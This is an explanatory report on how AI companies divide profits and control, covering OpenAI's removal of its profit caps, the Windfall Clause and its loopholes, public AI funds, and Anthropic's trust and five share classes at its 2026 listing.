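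The signatories' financial argument relied on OpenAI's own forecast. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and employees. Altman said in 2020 that it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to capture the value of AGI, and in 2023 he told Congress that binding legal commitments capped investors' profits. If OpenAI's forecast was even roughly right, most of the value would lie above the caps and belong to the nonprofit. The signatories wrote that removing the caps might therefore amount to a massive transfer of wealth from humanity to shareholders. They asked the attorneys general to obtain OpenAI's internal estimates of the value of profits above the caps.

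The size of that transfer depends on whether OpenAI becomes valuable enough to exceed the caps, which is unlikely. If it never does, the nonprofit's claim on the excess would have paid nothing, and the public would lose nothing by its removal. But the cap existed for the case in which one company became extraordinarily rich, and a small chance of many trillions of dollars can be worth more than a large chance of a few billion.

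The signatories cared even more about control. They argued that no sale price could compensate the nonprofit for losing it, because the money could not buy comparable influence over AGI. They compared this to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They also noted that OpenAI had cited investors' confusion about the caps as a reason to simplify its ownership, but had not explained why this required the nonprofit to give up control.

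### How OpenAI removed it

The pressure to remove the cap came from fundraising. A $6.6 billion round in 2024 depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap within two years, according to a Reuters report that Weiss quotes. In a court filing, OpenAI said investors had insisted on terms such as a right to get their money back with interest if the company failed to simplify its ownership.

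On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares, and use its wealth for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Critics objected, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who owned a competitor, was already suing to block the change. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over the outcome because they enforce the duties of charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and had its assets in California.

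On May 5, 2025, OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later, its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because the company did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity". In that passage the lawyers blamed the form of the shares, not nonprofit oversight, though the forum post *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* treats it as an admission that oversight had put investors off. In a second letter, Not for Private Gain called the new plan a possible step in the right direction and asked for more detail.

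OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, through a recapitalization, which replaces a company's existing ownership claims with new ones. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the recapitalization followed nearly a year of discussions with the two attorneys general, and that OpenAI made several changes as a result. Both officials indicated that they would not object to the recapitalization on the terms presented to them. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

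OpenAI says all its owners now hold the same ordinary stock, which rises in value in proportion to the company's success. Weiss is cautious about what this means for the profit caps, because the signatories of *Not for Private Gain* complained in November 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed the caps' current details. Still, a share that always gains in proportion to the company's success cannot also stop paying at a fixed multiple, so the caps appear to be gone.

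Competition explains the removal better than risk alone, because a cap of 20 or even 10 times their investment should have satisfied most people who invested in 2024. OpenAI's rivals sold ordinary shares, and investors who can buy uncapped shares elsewhere will want a lower price for capped ones. Because caps were negotiated separately, two holders of the same percentage could be entitled to different amounts, which made shares hard to value and trade. Early investors and employees also had a great deal to gain from removing the caps.

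The outcome also supports the signatories' point about control. OpenAI removed the caps but left the nonprofit in charge, and investors kept putting money in. At least formally, they gave up less money than under the old design and had almost as little voting power.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The Foundation exchanged its claim on all profits above the caps for a fixed proportion of the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts this stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, when the recapitalization closed. Microsoft received about 27%, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025). Microsoft, which has no right to appoint directors, therefore had a slightly larger profit entitlement than the Foundation, which appoints all of them.

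Whether the exchange was good for the Foundation depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The total of the old caps is not public, but suppose it was $1 trillion. The table compares the two arrangements on that assumption, leaving out the nonprofit's own capped stake and any later share issues.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
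| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the Foundation if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders imagined. If the caps had grown by 20% a year, the $1 trillion total would have reached about $6.2 trillion after 10 years, and the Foundation would have done better with its 26% than under the caps in every row.

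The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares. If OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year, the Foundation will receive additional equity. OpenAI calls this equity "significant" but has not specified the amount. The warrant restores part of the Foundation's claim on extreme success. The Foundation valued its rights to additional shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, and its existing equity at $140.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

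The Foundation's 26% stake has probably shrunk since then. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of new investment at a valuation of $852 billion, which would give the new investors about 14% of the company. If the Foundation bought none of those shares and had no protection against dilution, its stake fell to about 22%. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI reached in November, that stake would be worth about $275 billion.

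The OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion in assets at year-end, according to a tax filing reported by The New York Times and cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026). Most of this wealth is on paper. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025% of its assets, though it has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

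### What the nonprofit kept

The Foundation's powers over the company changed much less than its claim on the money.

| Right | Under the 2019 design | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits above the caps | Nonprofit | No caps; all shareholders share in proportion |
| Choosing the company's directors | Nonprofit's board controlled the company | Foundation appoints them and can remove them at any time |
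| Directors' duty | Mission ahead of investors' returns | Balance of mission, investors and affected people, with an exception for safety |
| Halting a release | Nonprofit's board | Foundation's safety committee |

In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers also promised that the company would need the nonprofit's consent to change its mission or sell itself. So even investors who bought most of the company could not choose a director or force a sale.

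The restructuring did weaken governance by loosening the directors' duty to the mission. Under the old agreements, the mission came first in every decision. The PBC statute alone would let the directors accept a somewhat more dangerous product for a much larger profit. But the terms that Delaware's attorney general published require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Much now depends on which decisions count as safety questions. Releasing a model that could help hackers clearly counts, but replacing thousands of workers' jobs or putting advertisements in a chatbot may not.

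Critics also point to a loss that isn't reflected in shareholdings, that of the nonprofit's control over AGI. In 2023 Altman told Congress that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* concludes from the May 2025 letter that the nonprofit would license the core technology rather than own it. Unlike an owner, a licensee normally can't decide who else may use a technology.

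The Foundation controls deployment most directly through its safety committee, which can halt a release. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits on the Foundation's board but attends meetings of the company's board only as a nonvoting observer. This gives him some distance from the company's commercial decisions.

Most of his fellow Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board, but that would still be only two out of about eight. The Foundation has the right to dismiss the company's directors, but with this much overlap, its directors would largely be dismissing themselves. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics, asked whether the Foundation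 was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

The boards had overlapped in different ways before, and that did not stop the nonprofit's directors from dismissing Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. The attorneys general can also enforce the Foundation's charitable duties. Weiss cites research suggesting that such enforcement is often weak because the officials have few resources and rarely act. They did act in OpenAI's case, and the nonprofit kept control that it had planned to give up.

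The recapitalization also changed the incentives of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under the caps, it had little to gain from profit until other owners had received their maximum. It now has a 26% stake in the company it is supposed to restrain, so it loses $2.6 billion if a decision reduces the company's value by $10 billion. Its charitable programmes also depend on the share price. The nonprofit therefore has a financial reason to resist delays, including justified ones.

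### OpenAI without the cap

The new structure remained in place after Musk's lawsuit reached a verdict in May 2026. In December, the Foundation still controlled the business, and OpenAI had spent much of the year preparing to sell shares to the public.

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a stock market listing. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had not decided on the timing. A Financial Times report cited in SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* suggests that a listing is unlikely before 2027.

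OpenAI has continued to raise private money. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had received about $11 billion by November 6, the first part of a round of up to $20 billion. The company had originally sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but reduced its target amid doubts about the industry's infrastructure spending.

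These sums are much larger than the $6.6 billion round of 2024, which fits OpenAI's claim that ordinary shares would attract more money. But OpenAI's revenue and investors' enthusiasm for AI also grew enormously in those two years, so the larger sums do not prove the claim. The 2026 investors put in more than $130 billion even though a nonprofit appointed the directors and could halt a release.

Restoring a cap would now be much harder than setting one was in 2019. The first investors agreed to a limit before they put in money, whereas the new ones paid for an uncapped share of the profits, so OpenAI would have to get their consent or compensate them. A stock market listing would add many thousands of shareholders with the same claim.

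## Can sharing a windfall replace sharing control?

Under OpenAI's profit cap, extreme profits were to go to a nonprofit that also controlled the company. The Windfall Clause, a proposal from the same period, would share profits without transferring control. An AI developer would sign a contract to share part of its profits with the public if those profits ever became enormous, but its shareholders would still choose its directors. This is the reverse of an arrangement that pays investors in full and gives control to someone else.

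### How the clause would work

Cullen O'Keefe recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that the phrase "windfall clause" comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. O'Keefe began researching the law behind the idea in 2018 as an intern at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) later set out the full proposal.

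"The Windfall Clause" suggests treating annual profits of at least 1% of world output as a windfall. Developers would commit to sharing part of it before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much. They would be more willing to sign at that stage, because each would probably never owe anything, than after they had come to expect a windfall.

The clause would work like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below only as an illustration. The dollar amounts assume world output of $110 trillion a year.

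| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate on profit in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $110 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

A company with a pre-tax profit of $2 trillion would owe:

- nothing on the first $110 billion
- 1% of the next $990 billion, or $9.9 billion
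- 20% of the remaining $900 billion, or $180 billion

The company would owe a total of $189.9 billion, about 9.5% of its profit. If its profit were $20 trillion, it would owe about $6.5 trillion, or 32%.

Because the thresholds are shares of world output, they rise if AI makes the world economy grow. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. They found no company in history whose profits would have reached the 20% rate.

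### Why a company might sign

Promising to share a windfall could win a company goodwill from customers, staff and governments long before it had to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. They also think governments would be less likely to seize or heavily tax a company that had already made this promise. In 1946 a mining company in the Belgian Congo, which had made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb, feared nationalisation and offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

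Sharing a windfall might also improve safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) start from models in which competition pushes developers to release AI before it is safe. If the winner had to share its profits, developers would lose less by coming second and have less reason to hurry. But Bova and colleagues point out that companies need a reason to join and must believe that the others will pay.

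Signing looked cheap in 2019. In an earlier paper, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion. The company would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting for the wait and for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the cost of signing at $649 million. They multiplied by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method divides by 1.1 and gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company.

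Signing could cost a leading developer far more now. Suppose it has a 10% chance of owing $190 billion a year, starting in ten years. At the same 10% discount rate, the expected payments are worth about $80 billion today. Investors might therefore prefer a rival that hadn't signed.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies could promise nonvoting shares instead of cash, and give new investors first claim on the windfall. But someone still has to bear the cost. If new shares were exempt from the clause, a startup could issue so many that the clause covered only a small fraction of its profits.

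### May directors agree to it?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act in its interests, but courts usually defer to their judgement about charitable gifts. The gifts must be reasonable, and judges have used the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In one case, courts upheld a museum gift that one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

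O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the directors sign, not by what the company eventually owes. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Those options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would be excessive pay for running a company then valued at about $100 million, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

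That defence weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, because the expected cost of signing rises. But OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, so their boards would have more freedom to sign than the boards O'Keefe and colleagues considered.

### How a company could escape

A developer could try to book its windfall in a subsidiary that never signed the contract. The contract could prevent this fairly easily by binding the parent company and counting the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it is. Moving the headquarters abroad would not end the obligation, although the recipients would need a court with power over the company's assets to enforce it.

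Reinvestment is harder to deal with. If the company in the example spent an extra $900 billion on research, its profit would fall to $1.1 trillion and it would owe $9.9 billion instead of $189.9 billion. If the research paid off later, the company would only have delayed its payment, because those profits would count then. But the recipients would lose the money for good if the benefit never appeared as profit, for example because executives enjoyed running a bigger company. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on the company's market value instead of its profit, since shareholders would object if managers pushed it down. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

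A developer could also avoid its obligation by selling its technology to a company that hadn't signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would itself count as profit, so the shareholders would gain only if the buyer overpaid. This reply holds once the technology is obviously worth trillions, but a developer that sold it early for $100 billion would owe nothing, because that amount is below the first threshold.

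*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, warns that a court would not undo such a sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. The recipients would have to claim damages for the windfall they might have received, and a judge could dismiss that loss as "remote speculation". The post suggests letting a panel of experts value the claim. Alternatively, it suggests promising a special class of shares, because courts are more willing to enforce a promise of something unique.

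Once audited accounts show a $2 trillion profit, the loss is no longer speculative, but the company might still refuse to pay. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning in court and would spend $5 billion on lawyers. Refusing would then cost it $81 billion on average, less than half of the $190 billion it owes.

The AI researcher Jan Leike made a broader version of this point in a 2020 critique that later appeared in the forum post *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He argues that a team with perhaps $10 million must draft a contract today that will hold up against a future company with trillions of dollars to spend on finding loopholes. He puts the ratio of resources at one to a million or more, and doubts that any court case has tested a ratio much beyond one to a thousand. A reader replied that a second billion dollars of legal work adds much less than the first, which seems right. The recipients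 of a clear claim worth $190 billion could probably also find someone to pay for their lawyers. Leike's argument is stronger if the company becomes powerful enough to influence legislators and judges, a danger that O'Keefe and colleagues admit the clause cannot remove.

*England & Wales & Windfalls* advises developers not to champion the windfall clause loudly or urge competitors to sign it, because doing so might break competition law. A company that follows this advice gives up some of the goodwill it signed to gain.

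No AI developer appears to have signed. OpenAI's abandoned profit cap was probably the closest that any leading developer came.

### Pledges and public funds

Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged 80% of their personal Anthropic equity to charitable causes in the company's listing documents, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Unlike the Windfall Clause, the pledge does not depend on a profit threshold, but it covers only the founders' shares. If the founders together held 10% of the company, charities would eventually get 8% of the company, and the 90% held by others would be unaffected.

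The pledge does not by itself transfer any control. The founders' votes come from a separate share with no claim on profits, so the founders can give away stock and keep those votes. However, a founder who sells too many shares can lose her place in the group that controls the votes.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also both pledged a large part of their shares to charity, according to *Anthropic files to go public, setting stage for huge IPO* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. For OpenAI, that presumably means its Foundation's stake. Anthropic also has a public benefit fund. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) treats who decides what the fund gives away as a separate question from who holds the votes.

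In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would require AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue to hand over 50% of their stock to a public fund. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* puts the fund at about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, about $1,000 for each American. A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and could use the fund's shareholder votes to block decisions about AI that it considered bad for the country.

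The companies have also shown some interest in public funds. OpenAI had already proposed one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to keep it in business.

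Critics quoted in Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund* warn that large state stakes could distort markets, discourage innovation and give the government too much influence over technology. Wilkins and Tucker reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that such critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership. The worry about government influence applies mainly to voting shares, and the state can own shares without using them to run the company. When the American government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

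### Meade's plan

The British economist James Meade had worked out a much larger version of this idea decades earlier. After 1945 the British government nationalised industries such as coal and the railways, and compensated the former owners with government bonds. The state now managed the industries, but interest on the bonds used up much of what it might have gained. In *Agathotopia* (1989) Meade proposed the opposite, which he called "topsy-turvy nationalisation". The state would gradually acquire about half of the country's capital, invest it through the financial markets and leave management to the companies. It would use the income to pay every citizen a "social dividend".

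Paying AI investors in full while moving control to a public body is closer to the British nationalisations than to Meade's plan. The investors keep the income, as the bondholders did, while the public body runs the business. The Windfall Clause is closer to Meade's plan, though it would take far less. O'Keefe and colleagues say openly that it shares profits from AI but not control of it, and that even if it paid in shares, those shares should not carry votes.

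As a side effect, Meade's plan makes it easier for one person to control a company, which matters more when the company has a few large owners. Suppose a company has 100 voting shares, and the state takes half of everyone's holdings and gives up the votes. The public gets half of the profits, but only 50 votes remain, so an owner needs 26 shares for a majority instead of 51.

Besides the dividend, Meade wanted workers and shareholders to run companies as partners, so citizens would have had a say at work as well as an income from capital.

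### Is an income enough?

The case for sharing only the money is that people will lose their wages if AI replaces their work, and a vote on how to train a model would not give them an income. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing AI's profits as a goal in its own right, partly to ease that loss and partly to compensate the people whose writing and art the models learned from. When many people share control, each also has very little of it. An extra $10,000 a year would make a large difference to most people's lives, while one vote among eight billion would almost never change a decision. A secure income also gives people some power, because they can refuse a bad job or leave a bad marriage.

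Current proposals would pay far less than that. The $189.9 billion in the earlier example comes to about $23 a year for each person in the world. The $1,000 from Sanders's fund is less than a week's pay for a typical full-time American worker. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need about $136 trillion to give every American $20,000 a year. Such payments could replace lost wages only if AI made the economy much richer and the public received a much larger share of the gains.

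Even a generous income would not protect people from some decisions. A dividend would not keep people safe if a company released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, and it would not give parents a say in what values a chatbot teaches their children. A right to income may even make the public less careful, just as OpenAI's Foundation now has a financial reason to resist delays. The treasury would receive its share of the profits from a risky release at once, while the harm might take years to appear. The New Republic similarly warns that Americans would own a profitable but toxic asset.

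A deeper problem is that people who live on a windfall depend on whoever pays it. Badly treated workers can strike because their employer needs them, but someone who lives on a dividend from automated companies has nothing to withhold. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her life at will, even if they never do. On this view, a generous company that could stop paying at will still dominates the people who live on its payments.

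Legal rights answer part of this objection. Pensioners also depend on payments from others, but few feel dominated, because the law sets what they are owed and they can vote against a government that cuts their pensions. So recipients may not need to control AI companies to be secure in their income, but they do need some control over the payment rules and over whoever could change them. This control would still give them no say over which models a company releases.

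### Who controls the fund?

The Windfall Clause could even concentrate power if managers chose how to spend the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a forum post on the 2020 proposal, warns that a chief executive would gain a huge budget for causes he favours. Suppose he owns 10% of the company. Without the clause, he can spend 10% of the profits as he likes. If the clause takes half, he keeps 5% for himself but may direct another 50% to charity. A politically active executive might prefer that, and he would have more reason to race a rival whose politics he disliked.

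O'Keefe and colleagues sketch arrangements in which the windfall goes to separate institutions. They suggest that the public elect some of the people who decide how to spend it, or that individuals be able to challenge those people in court. But a company that writes its own commitment may also choose the trustees. The forum post therefore recommends naming the recipients in advance, for example by paying everyone the same amount in cash.

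The Windfall Trust, a project to design such a fund, has adopted part of this idea. The Future of Life Institute describes a fund in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the poorest would receive an income first, but the project is still working out who would govern the fund and how to distribute the money.

Equal cash payments leave managers less to decide, though someone can still change the amount. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 under a formula set by law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year because Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Alaskans could at least vote the governor out, and he left office in 2018.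 Recipients of a global windfall fund would need some comparable power over its trustees.

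## How does Anthropic divide money from votes?

Anthropic's structure is roughly the reverse of the Windfall Clause. Its shareholders keep the profits, while a trust chooses most of the directors and the seven co-founders hold most of the other votes. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and gave the founders their extra votes in autumn 2026, just before it sold shares to the public.

### The trust of 2023

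Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives externalities as the reason for the trust. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation already let its directors weigh the public's interests, but they had little incentive to do so because they answered only to stockholders. Anthropic wanted the trust to give them that incentive.

The trust is a purpose trust with five seats for trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. It shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic intended the trust for rare decisions, such as whether to finish checking a model for catastrophic risks when a competitor might release one first, and did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business.

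Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither investors nor the public vote on them. The first five included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, but both left within a year. By the time of the listing, the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah chaired the trust, and its members included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who only pick directors may not need to know how a model works, but they need to notice when a director has missed a technical danger.

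The trust's power grew in stages. Anthropic gave it class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove some directors, and promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. In late 2023 the trust elected one of five directors. A spokesperson told TheWrap, in *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust would eventually elect three of the five but could never dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, the trust's appointees became a majority on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

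Investors also received protections in 2023, including the right to elect a director to a new board seat. Another protection, which Anthropic called a "failsafe," let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. The required supermajority would increase as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

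This clause limited how much the trust could cost investors. Fortune (2026) presents it as the key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's model better. But the clause also weakened protection of the mission, because an investor who thought the trust was holding down the share price could buy stock until it and its allies reached the threshold, strip the trust of its powers, and sell at a profit.

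### The five classes of shares

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts. The first draft had no special share for the founders, but a later one added it. The final structure has five classes of common stock.

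**Class A** is the stock that Anthropic sold to the public. Each share has one vote, but class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote, which covers everything stockholders decide except the election of the trust's directors. Holders also have a profit entitlement, but for now they can gain only by selling at a higher price, because Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

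**Class N** carries the same kind of profit entitlement but no vote, except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is to receive 5% of the company's stock, also as class N shares. When a holder transfers class N stock to an unrelated buyer, it generally becomes class A, which the buyer can vote.

**Class T** is a single share, held by the trust, that elects four of the seven directors but has no profit entitlement and generally no vote on other matters. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, in the prospectus, the company denies that the trustees have any authority over daily management or strategy. The two statements are compatible only if the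 check works through the directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but a board majority can, and the trust can replace directors who refuse to do so.

**Class F** is also a single share. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many class A shares Anthropic issues, and it has no profit entitlement. The founders can use it to decide mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

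Each founder has one vote on how to use the class F share, and a majority decides. If they cannot form a majority, the class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlock on a proposal that 60% of class A votes support, 60% of class F votes also go to it, and it passes. Public investors can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders deadlock.

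In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the founders, who run the company, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* summarises the more general argument for founder control, that leaders can plan for the long term without worrying about each quarter's share price.

**Class E** is for employees other than the founders. It carries no right to profits and votes only on limited matters. thezvi reports that employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. He also concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, so class E may matter more than its narrow voting rights suggest.

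### Who has how many votes?

After the offering, each founder held about 240 million class A shares. Financial Express puts that at 3.2% of the class and 1.6% of the general vote each. The founders' combined votes are:

1. Seven holdings of 3.2% make 22.4% of class A.
2. Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, so those shares supply about 11.2% of it.
3. Class F adds 50.1%, for a total of 61.3%.

The founders' share of the profits is much smaller than 22.4%, because class N shareholders are also entitled to profits. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* valued the shares in issue at $968 billion at the midpoint of the planned price range, which implies about 13.1 billion shares at $74 each. The founders own roughly 1.67 billion of these, or 13%. Their percentage of class A implies that the class has about 7.5 billion shares, so the other 5.6 billion are presumably class N. These estimates are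 rough, partly because the founders' holdings include some stock options.

| Holder | General vote | Profit entitlements (estimate) | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 61.3% | 13% | Can decide three seats |
| Other class A holders | 38.7% | 44% | Vote on the same three seats, but cannot outvote the founders if they agree |
| Class N holders | None | 43% | None |
| The trust | None | None | Elects four |

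The founders' share of the votes therefore exceeds their share of profits by about 48 percentage points. The gap is even wider for four founders, the smallest group that can control the general vote. They can direct the class F share even if the other three object. With their own class A shares, they would cast about 56.5% of the general vote while owning about 7% of the stock. If only three founders remained, two of them could direct the class F share.

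The founders are therefore in the position of the small-stake controller whom Bebchuk and colleagues modelled. If a decision of theirs cost shareholders $10 billion, the founders would together lose about $1.3 billion, or roughly $180 million each. Only about $36 million of each founder's loss would come from money not pledged to charity.

### How the founders' share ends

Class F has no fixed end date. A supermajority of the founders can have Anthropic redeem it. Otherwise, it lapses only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days and a further 450 days have passed. The company then redeems both class F and class E for nothing, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

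A founder can leave the LLC by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and the others can remove her for cause. But according to The Straits Times, "co-founders or their successors" count towards the minimum. If successors can replace founders who leave, class F could continue after all seven founders have left.

Even after class F has gone, investors would not control the board. The trust would still elect its four directors, and class A holders could take those seats back only with the votes of 85% of all class A shares. Because the rule counts every share, not voting has the same effect as voting against. The founders now hold 22% of the class, enough to block the change on their own, but that percentage will fall as they give shares away and as partners sell class N shares that turn into class A.

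The 85% rule appears to be what remains of the 2023 failsafe after the listing. Anthropic had said that the threshold would rise, so a high number was expected. The larger change is in who can act. In 2023, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust. If thezvi is right, the founders and employees now hold the power to overrule the trustees while class F exists.

Investors would also need longer to replace directors after the founders leave. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, and one group would stand for election each year. If the three seats outside the trust's control fell into different groups, class A holders would need three annual elections to replace all three directors. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect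 every director annually.

### The trust's fourth seat

The trust appoints four of the seven directors, a majority of one. One of those four appointments is less secure than the others, because a board committee that the founders control can help overrule it. Without that seat, the trust and the founders would have three directors each, and the seventh director would decide any vote that divided them.

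The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told The New York Times, in a report that DT Next reprinted, that the autumn changes had "watered down" the trust's authority but did not "fundamentally change the governance of the company". That seems right while the founders and trustees agree, but who fills the seventh seat would matter a great deal if the trustees wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei or delay a model that the executives wanted to release.

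Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that she could imagine something like OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman happening at Anthropic. At the time, the trust's planned majority would have given the trustees the stronger position in such a dispute. Since the listing, the founders have had formal ways to resist the trustees.

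The trust's power over the board has also helped the founders by qualifying Anthropic for an exemption from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent committees. Nasdaq gives this exemption to a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the directors. Anthropic has used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister and chairs the board, on the committee that nominates directors.

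### The listing

Anthropic's class A shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*. The price was above the original range of $70 to $78, and the company sold 19% more shares than first planned. The banks that ran the sale then exercised an option to buy another $12.2 billion of shares, and a private sale to suppliers raised $26 billion, bringing the total to about $120 billion.

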